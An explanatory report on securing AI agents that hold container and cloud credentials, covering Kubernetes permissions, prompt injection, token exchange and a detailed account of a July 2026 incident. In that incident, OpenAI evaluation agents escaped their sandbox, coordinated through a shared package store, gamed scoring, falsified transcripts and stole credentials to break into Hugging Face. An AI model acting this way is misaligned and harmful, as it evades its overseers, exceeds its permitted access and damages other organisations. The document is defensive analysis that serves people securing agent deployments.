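# Securing AI agents that can reach containers and credentials: permissions, isolation and logs

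## What agents, containers and runtime security are

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model marks the task as done. Companies now run agents on the same infrastructure as their other software, often in containers, which are groups of processes with a restricted view of the machine they run on. Many agents hold credentials, which are keys, passwords and tokens that let them change source code, clusters of machines or cloud accounts. Runtime security prevents, observes and stops harmful behaviour while software is running, rather than checking the software beforehand. Its methods were developed for programs whose behaviour was fixed in advance, so some of them work poorly for agents, which choose their actions as they run.

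### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. It starts with an event, such as a chat message, a call from another program or a timer. A program called the agent runtime combines the request with other information the model may need, such as standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and descriptions of the available tools. The model receives this as one list of messages and returns text. If the text contains a tool call, which is a request for one action such as running a command, the runtime extracts the call and its arguments, executes it and appends the output to the list. The model then works from the longer list. The loop ends when the model signals completion or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps. The paper covers personal assistants of the OpenClaw type, which people run on their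 own machines. It does not cover coding agents, but they run the same basic loop.

The model only produces text, often on a provider's servers, far from the files and clusters it affects. The runtime executes the model's requests, so a defender can add a check before execution without changing the model.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) identifies properties of the loop that matter more than others for security. Tool results re-enter the text that the model works from, so whatever one tool returns can influence which tool the model chooses next. The model selects tools and arguments during the run instead of following a fixed sequence. Agents also increasingly carry memory between sessions, so a bad instruction absorbed in one session can still affect later ones.

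The build-repair agent is an invented example. A software company compiles and tests its code automatically, in a process called a build. When a build fails, as often happens, the agent starts in a Kubernetes pod (a small group of containers, described below), reads the build log, edits the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request (a proposed change that awaits a reviewer's approval). The agent runs 200 times a day. Each run lasts 20 minutes and includes 40 tool calls, or one every 30 seconds on average, which adds up to 8,000 calls a day. A person who spent ten seconds reading each call would need more than 22 hours to read one day's calls.

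### Containers and the kernel they share

From inside, a container looks like a separate machine. On Linux, the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files, devices and processes, creates this appearance mainly with two features. One is the namespace, which, according to the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)*, wraps a system-wide resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own isolated copy. The eight kinds of namespace cover process IDs, the network, mount points (which determine the file tree a process sees), user and group IDs, the hostname, message channels between processes, clocks and the root of the control-group hierarchy. If the build-repair agent lists the running processes, it sees only those in its own container, though the host may be running hundreds of others.

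Control groups let the kernel limit and monitor each group of processes' use of resources such as memory and processor time, according to the Linux Programmer's Manual's *CGROUPS(7)*. If a test suite in the agent's container tries to use too much processor time, the kernel slows it down. If it uses too much memory, the kernel may kill it. Neighbouring containers keep running in both cases.

Neither feature gives the container its own kernel. Every container on the host sends its system calls, the requests a program makes to do things like open a file or start another program, to the same kernel. Podala Narasimha points out that a single vulnerability in that kernel is enough for code to escape. A sandbox is any environment meant to limit what the code inside can read, change or contact. A container is one kind, and a microVM, a small, fast-starting virtual machine with a separate kernel,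 is a stronger kind.

An image is a package of all the files a container needs. Operators start containers from an image and, by convention, never alter them while they run. To change anything, they build a new image and replace the container. Security tools rely on this convention. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin of the US standards institute NIST, describes it as a security benefit because an organisation can test and then deploy exactly the same software and configuration.

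### Pods, service accounts and secrets

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs containers across a cluster of machines. The pod is its smallest unit of deployment. According to the Kubernetes documentation page *Pods*, the containers in a pod share one network address, can share storage, and reach one another as programs on a single machine would. If a team adds a helper such as a log collector to the build-repair agent's pod, the agent can reach it.

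People and programs change the cluster through the API server, a central service that checks each request against access rules. Programs identify themselves to it with a service account, which is an account for software instead of a person. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains that a pod gets the default account of its namespace if no other account is specified. (A Kubernetes namespace is a named division of the cluster, unrelated to Linux namespaces.) Kubernetes also places the account's token inside the pod unless someone switches this off. The default account can do almost nothing until somebody grants it permissions, and in current versions the token is short-lived. But teams do grant permissions, and an agent with a shell can then use all of them, including those its task doesn't require.

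Secrets are the Kubernetes objects that hold passwords, tokens and keys. According to Kubernetes' *Secrets*, the cluster's database stores them unencrypted by default, and anyone with permission to create a pod in a namespace can use that permission to read every secret there. A pod receives secrets as files or as environment variables, which are settings that a process normally passes on to the programs it starts. If the build-repair agent gets its source-control token as an environment variable, every test it runs may inherit the token, including tests in code that the agent just wrote. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls this ambient authority, meaning power that an agent has simply because of where it runs.

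### What runtime security watches

Programs need system calls to do almost anything important, so the kernel is a good place to observe them. Falco and Tetragon, which Podala Narasimha recommends, record or block events in the kernel, mostly new processes, file access and network connections. Both tools use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. Outside the kernel, the API server can log the requests it receives, and cloud providers log what each identity does with their services.

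Interpreting a list of events requires some idea of what is normal. Some tools use rules written in advance, such as one that raises an alarm when a web server starts a shell. Others learn a profile of normal behaviour. Palo Alto Networks, a vendor, describes a product that studies each image for an hour and then tests the resulting model for 24 hours, with a further 24 hours of learning if the behaviour changes. The product then enforces the model and looks for departures from it.

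Kernel records can establish that a shell started at 14:02 and opened a certain file, but they don't show why an agent requested the shell. If a sentence in a build log prompted the request, the kernel handled that sentence as ordinary text and recorded nothing about its meaning.

### Three assumptions that agents weaken

Learned profiles rely on a workload behaving much the same on every run. *Container Runtime Protection*, a chapter of O'Reilly's book *Container Security*, argues that all containers from one image should behave alike, so a single profile can cover them all. An agent's image is also fixed, but the agent's behaviour depends on the model, the prompt and all the content that enters the context as well. Pirch and colleagues likewise observe that one skill, a written description of how to do a kind of task, can lead to different tool calls depending on the model and the surrounding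 text. One run of the build-repair agent may change a line of configuration, while the next may install a compiler and rewrite half a module, and both may be good repairs.

The difficulty of profiling the build-repair agent is not entirely new. Palo Alto Networks already lists containers for Jenkins, a build server, as difficult to model because they are so dynamic, and the agent does similar work. A profile of its usual behavior therefore loses much of its value. A list of things it should never do remains useful, because the agent has no reason to load a kernel module or contact the payroll database, whatever a build log contains.

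Another assumption is that a program will not treat the data it reads as instructions. Conventional software often violates this assumption, but programmers treat the violation as a bug. In SQL injection, text from a web form reaches a database as part of a command, and the programmer can fix the fault by passing the text separately. In prompt injection, an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against treating the two alike because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, NCSC experts warned that this class of weakness may never be fully mitigated and said defenders should look for ways to reduce its impact.

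On a cluster, malicious instructions can arrive in ordinary operational data. Podala Narasimha's examples are a log line from an attacker-controlled workload, a note attached to a Kubernetes object, a field in an incident ticket and the description of a third-party tool. The build-repair agent's job is to read such material. A build log may include output from packages that outsiders wrote, and anyone who can influence that output can put text in front of the model. All four assistants in a case study by Pirch and colleagues fed trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, including IronClaw, whose developers made security a main design goal.

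People also read logs on the assumption that the identity in an entry shows who made the decision. This was nearly true of older automation, because a known person had written the script and the script did what it was written to do. If the build-repair agent's service account opens a pull request that weakens a password check, the log entry is accurate, but the decision may trace back to the engineer who set up the agent, the developer whose change broke the build, a stranger's text in a log the agent read, or no one, if the model simply made a mistake. Podala Narasimha includes such untraceable actions among ten classes of threat to agents on Kubernetes.

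Goel describes a related case, in which a company assistant has broad access to source code. A user without permission to open a repository asks the assistant for its contents, and the assistant, which has permission, provides them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. If the repository's log names only the assistant, an investigator cannot tell from it which user the assistant was acting for.

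### Three sources of harm

Recent research has focused mostly on injected instructions. Goel gives the example of a coding agent that finds shell commands in a repository's introductory file and runs them as part of its analysis. The commands have access to the container's credentials and send them to the attacker. Every component works as intended, so there is no software flaw to patch.

An agent can cause harm through its own errors, without an attacker. Podala Narasimha's threat model includes model mistakes, hallucination and feedback loops, as when an agent repeatedly restarts or resizes a service to try to fix it. The build-repair agent might mistake a directory of test data for temporary files and delete it, or repair the wrong branch.

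An agent may also pursue its assigned task by forbidden means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls that kept them off the internet and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. They did it to find the test's answers, according to Bailey (2026) in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*. In a more ordinary case, a build-repair agent might delete a failing test to make the build pass, or come across a token with wider rights and use it to skip review. For the defender, this differs from error in how the agent responds to an obstacle. If a mistaken command is refused, the matter may well end there. An agent intent on finishing its task may try another route, so one refusal in a log can be the first of several attempts.

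Goel measured some of this on a small scale, with an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and could read and write files, run shell commands, send web requests and start a build pipeline. Each of four scenarios ran ten times without defences and ten times with a light one, 80 runs in all. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond the intended scope of its task. These are the results without defences:

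| Scenario | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Agent uses the shell where file tools would do | 40% |
| Agent follows instructions hidden in repository files | 90% |
| Agent gets at secrets through environment variables | 100% |
| Pipeline script sends secrets out | 100% |

The shell scenario is the closest to honest error, because nobody attacked the agent and it still sought more power than it needed. Light defences, such as filtering file contents or removing secrets from the environment, substantially reduced unsafe outcomes. However, ten runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Nine unsafe runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Goel also chose the scenarios to illustrate risks already on the list. The experiment is good evidence that a capable model readily behaves this way in a careless set-up, but poor evidence of how often this happens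 in a real one.

### Containing the agent and improving its behaviour

Podala Narasimha argues that defenders should not rely on the model for guarantees: "The model is not a security boundary." Podala Narasimha assumes that after a successful injection the attacker chooses every later tool and argument, and requires each security control to hold even then. Training, system prompts (standing instructions that the operator places before the task) and classifiers that screen inputs make misbehaviour less likely, but an attacker can search for cases where they fail. Pirch and colleagues similarly argue that later text can override the security rules in an assistant's instruction files, because those rules work only through the model. They would treat the model like a user of an operating system, who is untrusted and whose every action passes through a mediator.

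The argument for also working on the model's behaviour is that making harm less likely is worthwhile. Goel recommends lightweight input checks and human approval for high-risk operations, but concedes that approval is slow and that approvers tire. Podala Narasimha accepts that such measures reduce the probability of harm, but argues for containment on the basis of design, without testing the proposed framework or reporting measured attack success rates.

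The positions are compatible because training reduces how often an agent makes damaging calls, while permissions and isolation limit the harm each call can do. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the build-repair agent's tool calls would do damage. At 8,000 calls a day, that is about four damaging calls every five days. Better training that cuts the rate tenfold brings it down to roughly one every twelve days, a large gain that still leaves 29 a year. The harm from each of those depends on whether permissions and isolation confine the agent to a throwaway container or let it reach the production cluster. An attacker who finds wording that triggers damaging calls can reuse it, and in the runs that read it the rate may climb from one in 100,000 to near certainty, but the limits on what the agent can reach stay the same.

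Containment leaves some risks that only behaviour and review can address. The build-repair agent must be able to edit code and open pull requests, so no permission rule can stop it from opening a bad one. Review can serve as containment or as a behavioural defence, depending on who does it. A person or a fixed rule outside the pod can still block an action after the agent is compromised, but a second language model that reads the same build log may be misled by the same sentence.

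The two kinds of protection conflict only when a team treats one as a reason to drop the other. The most common temptation is to leave a production credential in the pod because the system prompt forbids the agent to use it. Once the agent is compromised, the prompt no longer restrains it, and the credential is still in the pod.

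## What the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident showed defenders

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks requires an agent to find and exploit a software weakness. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards its customers get, to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents got out of the test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service they were allowed to use for installing software packages.

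Most of the public detail comes from the two companies. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also published an independent study, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents sent one another. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. The study did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went or the remedies. On those questions defenders depend on the companies' own accounts, though OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings.

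Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but believed that a scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked, and less to steal answers, the motive given in early reports. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The build-repair agent is in a similar position whenever it cannot fix a build with the tools it has.

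### The controls OpenAI had in place

Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container. The workloads in the incident had no direct internet access. They got packages through Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which OpenAI hosted internally and which had internet access to fetch packages from public sources. A security tool also monitored the research environment. The build-repair agent would need a similar arrangement because it also has to install packages without unrestricted internet access.

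OpenAI had separated the containers from one another, but they could all leave files in Artifactory. OpenAI says in its technical report that many workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. Wijk and colleagues point out that Artifactory also did not keep one user's activity separate from another's. The permissions an agent needed to install a package were enough to leave a message for another agent.

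OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents with automated checks, but it did not run those checks on these evaluations.

### Warnings from May to July

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. Neither observation prompted a wider response.

On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep (a scan for services that accept connections). Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it went on for another week. Agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before the alert, but OpenAI's account does not suggest that the responders knew this.

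The agents' activity ended because they overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders investigating an alert found an unauthorised user account and plug-ins that could run commands. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads, blocked the route the agents had used to get administrator rights and limited the kinds of request they could make. It also told JFrog about the flaw.

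OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent again reached a public website through Artifactory, and that afternoon the message board reappeared in a different form. The repairs had closed the known routes, but Artifactory still had internet access and agents could still write to it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand how much the communication mattered. Two groups of its staff had already seen the board, in May and on 27 June.

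The next alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The monitoring tool had flagged unusual identity-related calls from accounts belonging to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 entries in OpenAI's secrets store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and took control of a machine in a Kubernetes cluster.

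Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected its agents with Hugging Face, and on 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and had seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory during its investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

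### What the agents reached

OpenAI's technical report confirms the following access at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July:

- Agents ran code on 41 production workers, the programs that process uploaded datasets.
- They gained full control of at least one production machine.
- They obtained administrator-equivalent access to one connected Kubernetes cluster, which OpenAI elsewhere calls read-only, and created a highly privileged pod in another.
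- They downloaded four private code repositories and took production credentials, including some for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging platform.

They went from a single worker pod to administrative and machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and the company checked that its container images and published packages were clean. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that Hugging Face later said the only customer content accessed was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. OpenAI describes agents copying private files from CyberGym, a related benchmark, including a 731 MB file from a user's account. The Hugging Face and OpenAI accounts may overlap, but they do not obviously match.

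The damage extended to other organisations. Agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left accessible without a login, and used someone else's exposed credentials to store files with a company that OpenAI does not name. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

### Permissions that widened the damage, and some that held

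The agents first gained access at Hugging Face through software flaws. Most of what they reached afterwards depended on credentials and permissions they found there.

| Credential | What it allowed |
|---|---|
| Production credentials in the workers' environment variables | Access to other services for any agent that could read one worker's settings |
| A worker's service-account token | Reading a secret for the tool that manages cluster access, which listed about 54 clusters and other Kubernetes destinations |
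| A VPN key kept in a Kubernetes secret | Joining an outside machine to the internal network, and from there reaching private source code |
| A production machine's temporary credential | Reading that machine's own record and its pod; Kubernetes refused requests for wider listings and for secrets |

The last credential came from the metadata service, a local address from which programs on a cloud machine can obtain that machine's credentials. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models involved, obtained this credential and used it to request secrets from the cluster. The cluster refused because the credential's identity had no right to the secrets, so the refusal did not depend on anyone noticing the agent or judging its intentions. However, other agents read secrets from the same company's clusters with other credentials. A narrow permission limits only the identity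 it is attached to, so one over-permissioned service account can undo much of the benefit.

Other boundaries partly held. On 9 July an agent that already controlled the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound network rules blocked it. The agent then used Artifactory, a permitted service, as a route out. Modal said its platform's isolation was never compromised, although the agents controlled a customer's container on it.

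On 13 July, in a case close to the build-repair agent's work, agents changed a private Hugging Face repository and opened a draft pull request. Nobody merged it, but opening it had already started an automated build that ran the agents' code. Teams that rely on review before merging should therefore also limit what their build systems can do with unreviewed changes.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written early in the investigation, concludes that once the agents could run code, they relied mainly on exposed service credentials. It recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials. Tailscale, the vendor whose VPN key the agents stole, says that workload identity (short-lived credentials issued to a running program in place of a stored key) and safer defaults could have reduced the risk. Tailscale sells such features, but its advice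 agrees with that of SANS, which has no product at stake. Hugging Face concluded that attackers working at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### How Hugging Face detected and reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to separate likely attacks from the daily noise of security alerts. The system linked several alerts, none of which revealed the attack on its own. Agents had first extracted credentials from a worker early on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July.

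The delay seems to have come after detection. *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, by the security vendor Kaspersky, credits Hugging Face's system with detecting the attack and uses the case to argue for set escalation paths and regular drills. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day, which implies that this did not reliably happen over that weekend. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends.

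Hugging Face published its detailed timeline of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The companion replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives a total of 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. About two thirds of the actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday, going by the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed, so the total is a better measure of the agents' persistence than of the damage. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, added that every destructive request the agents made to a cloud service was simulated.

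Hugging Face had language-model agents read the whole log, put events in order, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real effects from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

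The reconstruction was published without an error rate. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable, and their automated searches missed some cases they knew about. A few of the agents in the attack had also falsified parts of their transcripts. The two companies' records agree on the credentials and the outside account, so the broad course of events is well supported, but exact counts of actions are less certain.

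### What the two companies changed

Besides the new paging rule, Hugging Face took these steps:

- It closed the two routes by which an uploaded dataset could run code on its workers.
- It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution.
- It tightened the rules that decide which changes its clusters accept.

OpenAI first acted to stop the activity. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym, required every workload in the research container service to run in a microVM, and initially blocked all outbound traffic from those workloads. It later removed Artifactory from the service. Stopping the models took longer. By 23 July OpenAI had reports that all workloads using the main model's family were shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version of the model.

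OpenAI's longer programme, announced in August, includes these measures:

- Two independent layers of network control will surround high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.
- Automated monitors will read the reasoning and actions of tool-using models in training and evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
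- Responders who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false positive.
- OpenAI is writing rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The 30-minute rule most directly addresses the decision of 27 June. It requires responders to show that a run is safe to continue, which they did not have to do that day. The other measures were still partly in development in August, and OpenAI published no test results for them.

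### OpenAI's test of its production safeguards

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems outside its task. OpenAI used it to compare the simple system prompts given to research models with its production set-up, which combines the production system prompt and the harness (the agent runtime). In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than a hundred times lower with the production set-up. The technical report describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one place and as that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another.

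This result is useful because a system prompt and a harness are easy to add. But "can drop" describes the best case rather than the average, and OpenAI gives no number of runs or underlying rates. It changed the harness and the prompt together, so it is unclear which one helped. OpenAI also does not name the model it tested, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the model that drove the attack, so the result may not apply to that model.

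The test also measures a tendency, while a defender has to plan for many agents. About 700 agents joined the attack, so a hundredfold reduction would leave seven. One agent was enough to find 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and post them for the rest. But seven agents might never have formed a working group, so the benefit could be more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI also ran two of its other safeguards on records of the incident. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI's current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. These warnings would have helped only if people had acted on them, and on 27 June people had a warning and let the run continue.

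### What one case can and cannot establish

This single incident showed that agents in separate containers can find one another through a shared service, and that a group of them can use stored credentials to take control of a company's clusters over a weekend. Defenders whose threat models omitted these possibilities now have reason to include them.

The incident does not show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary deployments. These agents worked on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards and very large reasoning budgets, and the main model had been trained for persistence. The build-repair agent has an easier job and would normally run with production safeguards. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges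 independent root-cause investigations*. The behaviour is therefore not confined to one laboratory test, but the list can't be used to calculate a rate because it omits the runs in which nothing went wrong.

It is also hard to say which missing control would have prevented the attack. Removing the shared credential on 6 July did not stop the agents, which had another route within two days. Removing Artifactory's internet access would have closed that second route, but hundreds of agents were searching in parallel and might have found a third. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. They may be right, but this incident is weak evidence for their view because OpenAI's controls had ordinary gaps and its staff let a flagged run continue.

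## Listing what the agent can reach and cutting its permissions

The first step is to list everything the agent's container can read, change or contact, and then everything each of those can reach in turn. OpenAI's sandboxes, for example, reached the internet through a package store.

### The reach inventory

Mounted files are directories from the host or shared storage that appear inside the container. An agent that can write to a build cache used by other teams can alter their builds.

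Programs send commands to a container engine, such as Docker, through a file called a socket. Teams sometimes mount this socket in a container so that a build can create images. The engine usually has full rights over the machine, so any program that can send it commands effectively has those rights too.

A container with host network access shares the machine's network connection, so it can contact services meant only for programs on that machine. A service account gives the agent every permission that teams have granted the account, including any they have forgotten. Tools need to be checked separately because a tool server may hold credentials that the container lacks, and the agent can use them by calling the tool.

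A running container may not match its pod definition, so it is worth inspecting both. Running `kubectl auth can-i --list` with the agent's token lists what Kubernetes would let the agent do in a namespace.

Suppose the build-repair agent was set up in a hurry at a company with 60 repositories. Its inventory might look like this:

| What the agent can reach | What that leads to | Decision |
|---|---|---|
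| Its working copy of the code, writable | This run's files | Keep |
| Build cache shared by all teams, writable | Every later build that uses the cache | Make read-only |
| Container-engine socket | The whole machine and every container on it | Remove; a separate service builds images |
| Host network | Services meant only for local programs | Remove |
| Service account that can edit the build namespace | Every secret in the namespace, through a new pod | Remove the token; the task does not involve the cluster |
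| Source-control token for all 60 repositories, with merge rights | Production, through merged code | Replace with read access to the repository that failed; a separate step opens the pull request |
| Build-log tool | Other teams' logs and any passwords printed in them | Limit to the failed build |
| Company chat tool | Every employee | Remove |
| Package store | The internet, and files left by other agents | Keep, with network restrictions |

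After these cuts, the agent can still repair builds, but the only code it can change directly is its own working copy.

Agent developers often leave excess access in place. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 popular open-source agents for security testing, using default settings with every optional protection switched on. An attacker who controlled the system being tested could reach the operator's own machine through ten of the agents. Three of those ten had no sandbox. The other nine agents in the study used containers, which failed to protect the machine in seven cases. Containers repeatedly had more permissions than they needed, and little separated the part of the agent that ran commands from its more privileged parts.

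Security-testing agents need unusual freedom and deal with hostile systems by design, so these proportions may not apply to agents that repair builds. The same faults could easily occur in the build-repair agent, though, because it also runs commands in a container close to more privileged software.

### A separate identity for each agent

Permissions attach to identities, so if three agents share a service account, each gets every permission that any of them needs. Podala Narasimha therefore gives every agent, and every class of tool server, its own service account, never uses the default account, and gives no token to pods that do not call the Kubernetes API.

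*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, led by Australia's ASD's ACSC. It recommends giving each agent its own keys or certificates and an entry in a trusted registry. Under the guidance, systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and operators should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. That comparison can reveal an agent that somebody started for a trial and forgot.

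People also let agents use their identities. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes developers who run an agent on their own machine under their login. The agent then has all the developer's access, and other systems cannot tell the agent from the developer.

### Acting for a user

An agent with a separate identity can still act as a confused deputy, using its permissions on behalf of someone who has fewer. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software patches and can write to the whole file system. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

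The usual remedy is to allow a request only if both the user and the agent have permission. If a developer can access 25 of the company's repositories and the agent can access 40, with 15 in common, the agent can open only those 15 when helping that developer. The task's own limits may narrow access further, even to a single repository. In the patching example, the request to delete the logs would fail because the user had no right to delete them.

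This check works well against a user who tries to borrow the agent's power, but it does much less against prompt injection. If a senior engineer asks the agent to read a log containing a stranger's instructions, the check may well pass because the engineer has permission to do what the stranger wants. Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and propose tracking where content came from as well as who delegated authority. The agent could then make a tool call only if the text that prompted it came from a source entitled to prompt that call. This is hard to build because a model mixes everything it reads. The review found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and contest it afterwards.

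When an agent runs unattended, such as after an overnight build failure, no user has asked it to act. It is simpler to let the agent act under its own identity with very narrow permissions than to treat the developer whose change broke the build as the user, since that developer never delegated any authority to it.

### Token exchange

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to other services. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, adds a procedure called token exchange, in which a program hands in one token and receives another. Suppose a developer named Maria asks the build-repair agent to look at a failed build.

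1. Maria logs in, and a gateway in front of the agent's tools receives a token that identifies her.
2. The gateway sends this to the company's authorization server as the subject token, which identifies the person the new token is for. It also sends the agent's own token as the actor token, which identifies who will be acting.
3. The server verifies both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Maria.
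4. The server issues a new token with fewer permissions and a short life.

In simplified form, the new token might contain these fields:

```
sub:    maria
act:    build-repair-agent
aud:    source-control
scope:  read checkout-service
exp:    14:20
```

The subject field, `sub`, names Maria, and the actor field, `act`, names the agent. The remaining fields limit the token to one service, one repository and a few minutes. The source-control service can check both parties' permissions and record both names. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only Maria, but this is a poor choice for agents because the service cannot distinguish her actions from the agent's.

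Token exchange puts both names in the token, but the receiving service still has to check them. If it checks only `sub`, the agent can do anything Maria can within the token's scope.

If the agent passes part of its work to a second agent, the actor field can hold a nested record of earlier actors, but the standard sets no common rules for validating that record, according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a draft that proposes six ways to do it. Different kinds of token also lack a consistent way to represent the actor, according to another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026). A third draft, IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, would have named the agent when the user gave consent, but it has expired. A company can use token exchange today for one agent and its own services, but for chains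 of agents that cross company boundaries, it would have to agree the rules with each partner.

### Role rules in Kubernetes

Kubernetes usually controls who may do what through role-based access control (RBAC). A role lists verbs, such as get, update or delete, and the kinds of object they apply to. A binding attaches the role to an identity.

The build-repair agent needs no role. Suppose the company also runs a scaling agent, which watches how busy each service is and changes how many copies of it are running. Podala Narasimha recommends limiting an agent's role to particular namespaces, starting with read-only verbs and leaving out these permissions:

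| Permission to leave out | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| `pods/exec` | Running commands inside other containers, with their credentials |
| `secrets` | Reading stored passwords and keys |
| `serviceaccounts/token` | Issuing tokens for other service accounts |
| Roles and role bindings | Widening the agent's own permissions |

Leaving `secrets` out of the agent's permissions achieves little if the agent can still read them by creating pods or editing deployments, which specify what Kubernetes runs and in how many copies. The scaling agent needs neither permission, because the narrower `deployments/scale` permission lets it change only the number of copies.

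Read-only access also needs care. Some teams type passwords straight into pod definitions, and anyone who can read the definition can read the password.

### Admission policies

With write access to `deployments/scale`, the agent can still stop the service by setting the number of copies to zero. No role can forbid this while allowing other changes to the number. RBAC checks who is making the request, the verb, and the object's kind, name and namespace. Scaling from five copies to six uses the same verb on the same object as scaling from five to zero, and RBAC does not check the request body, which contains the number.

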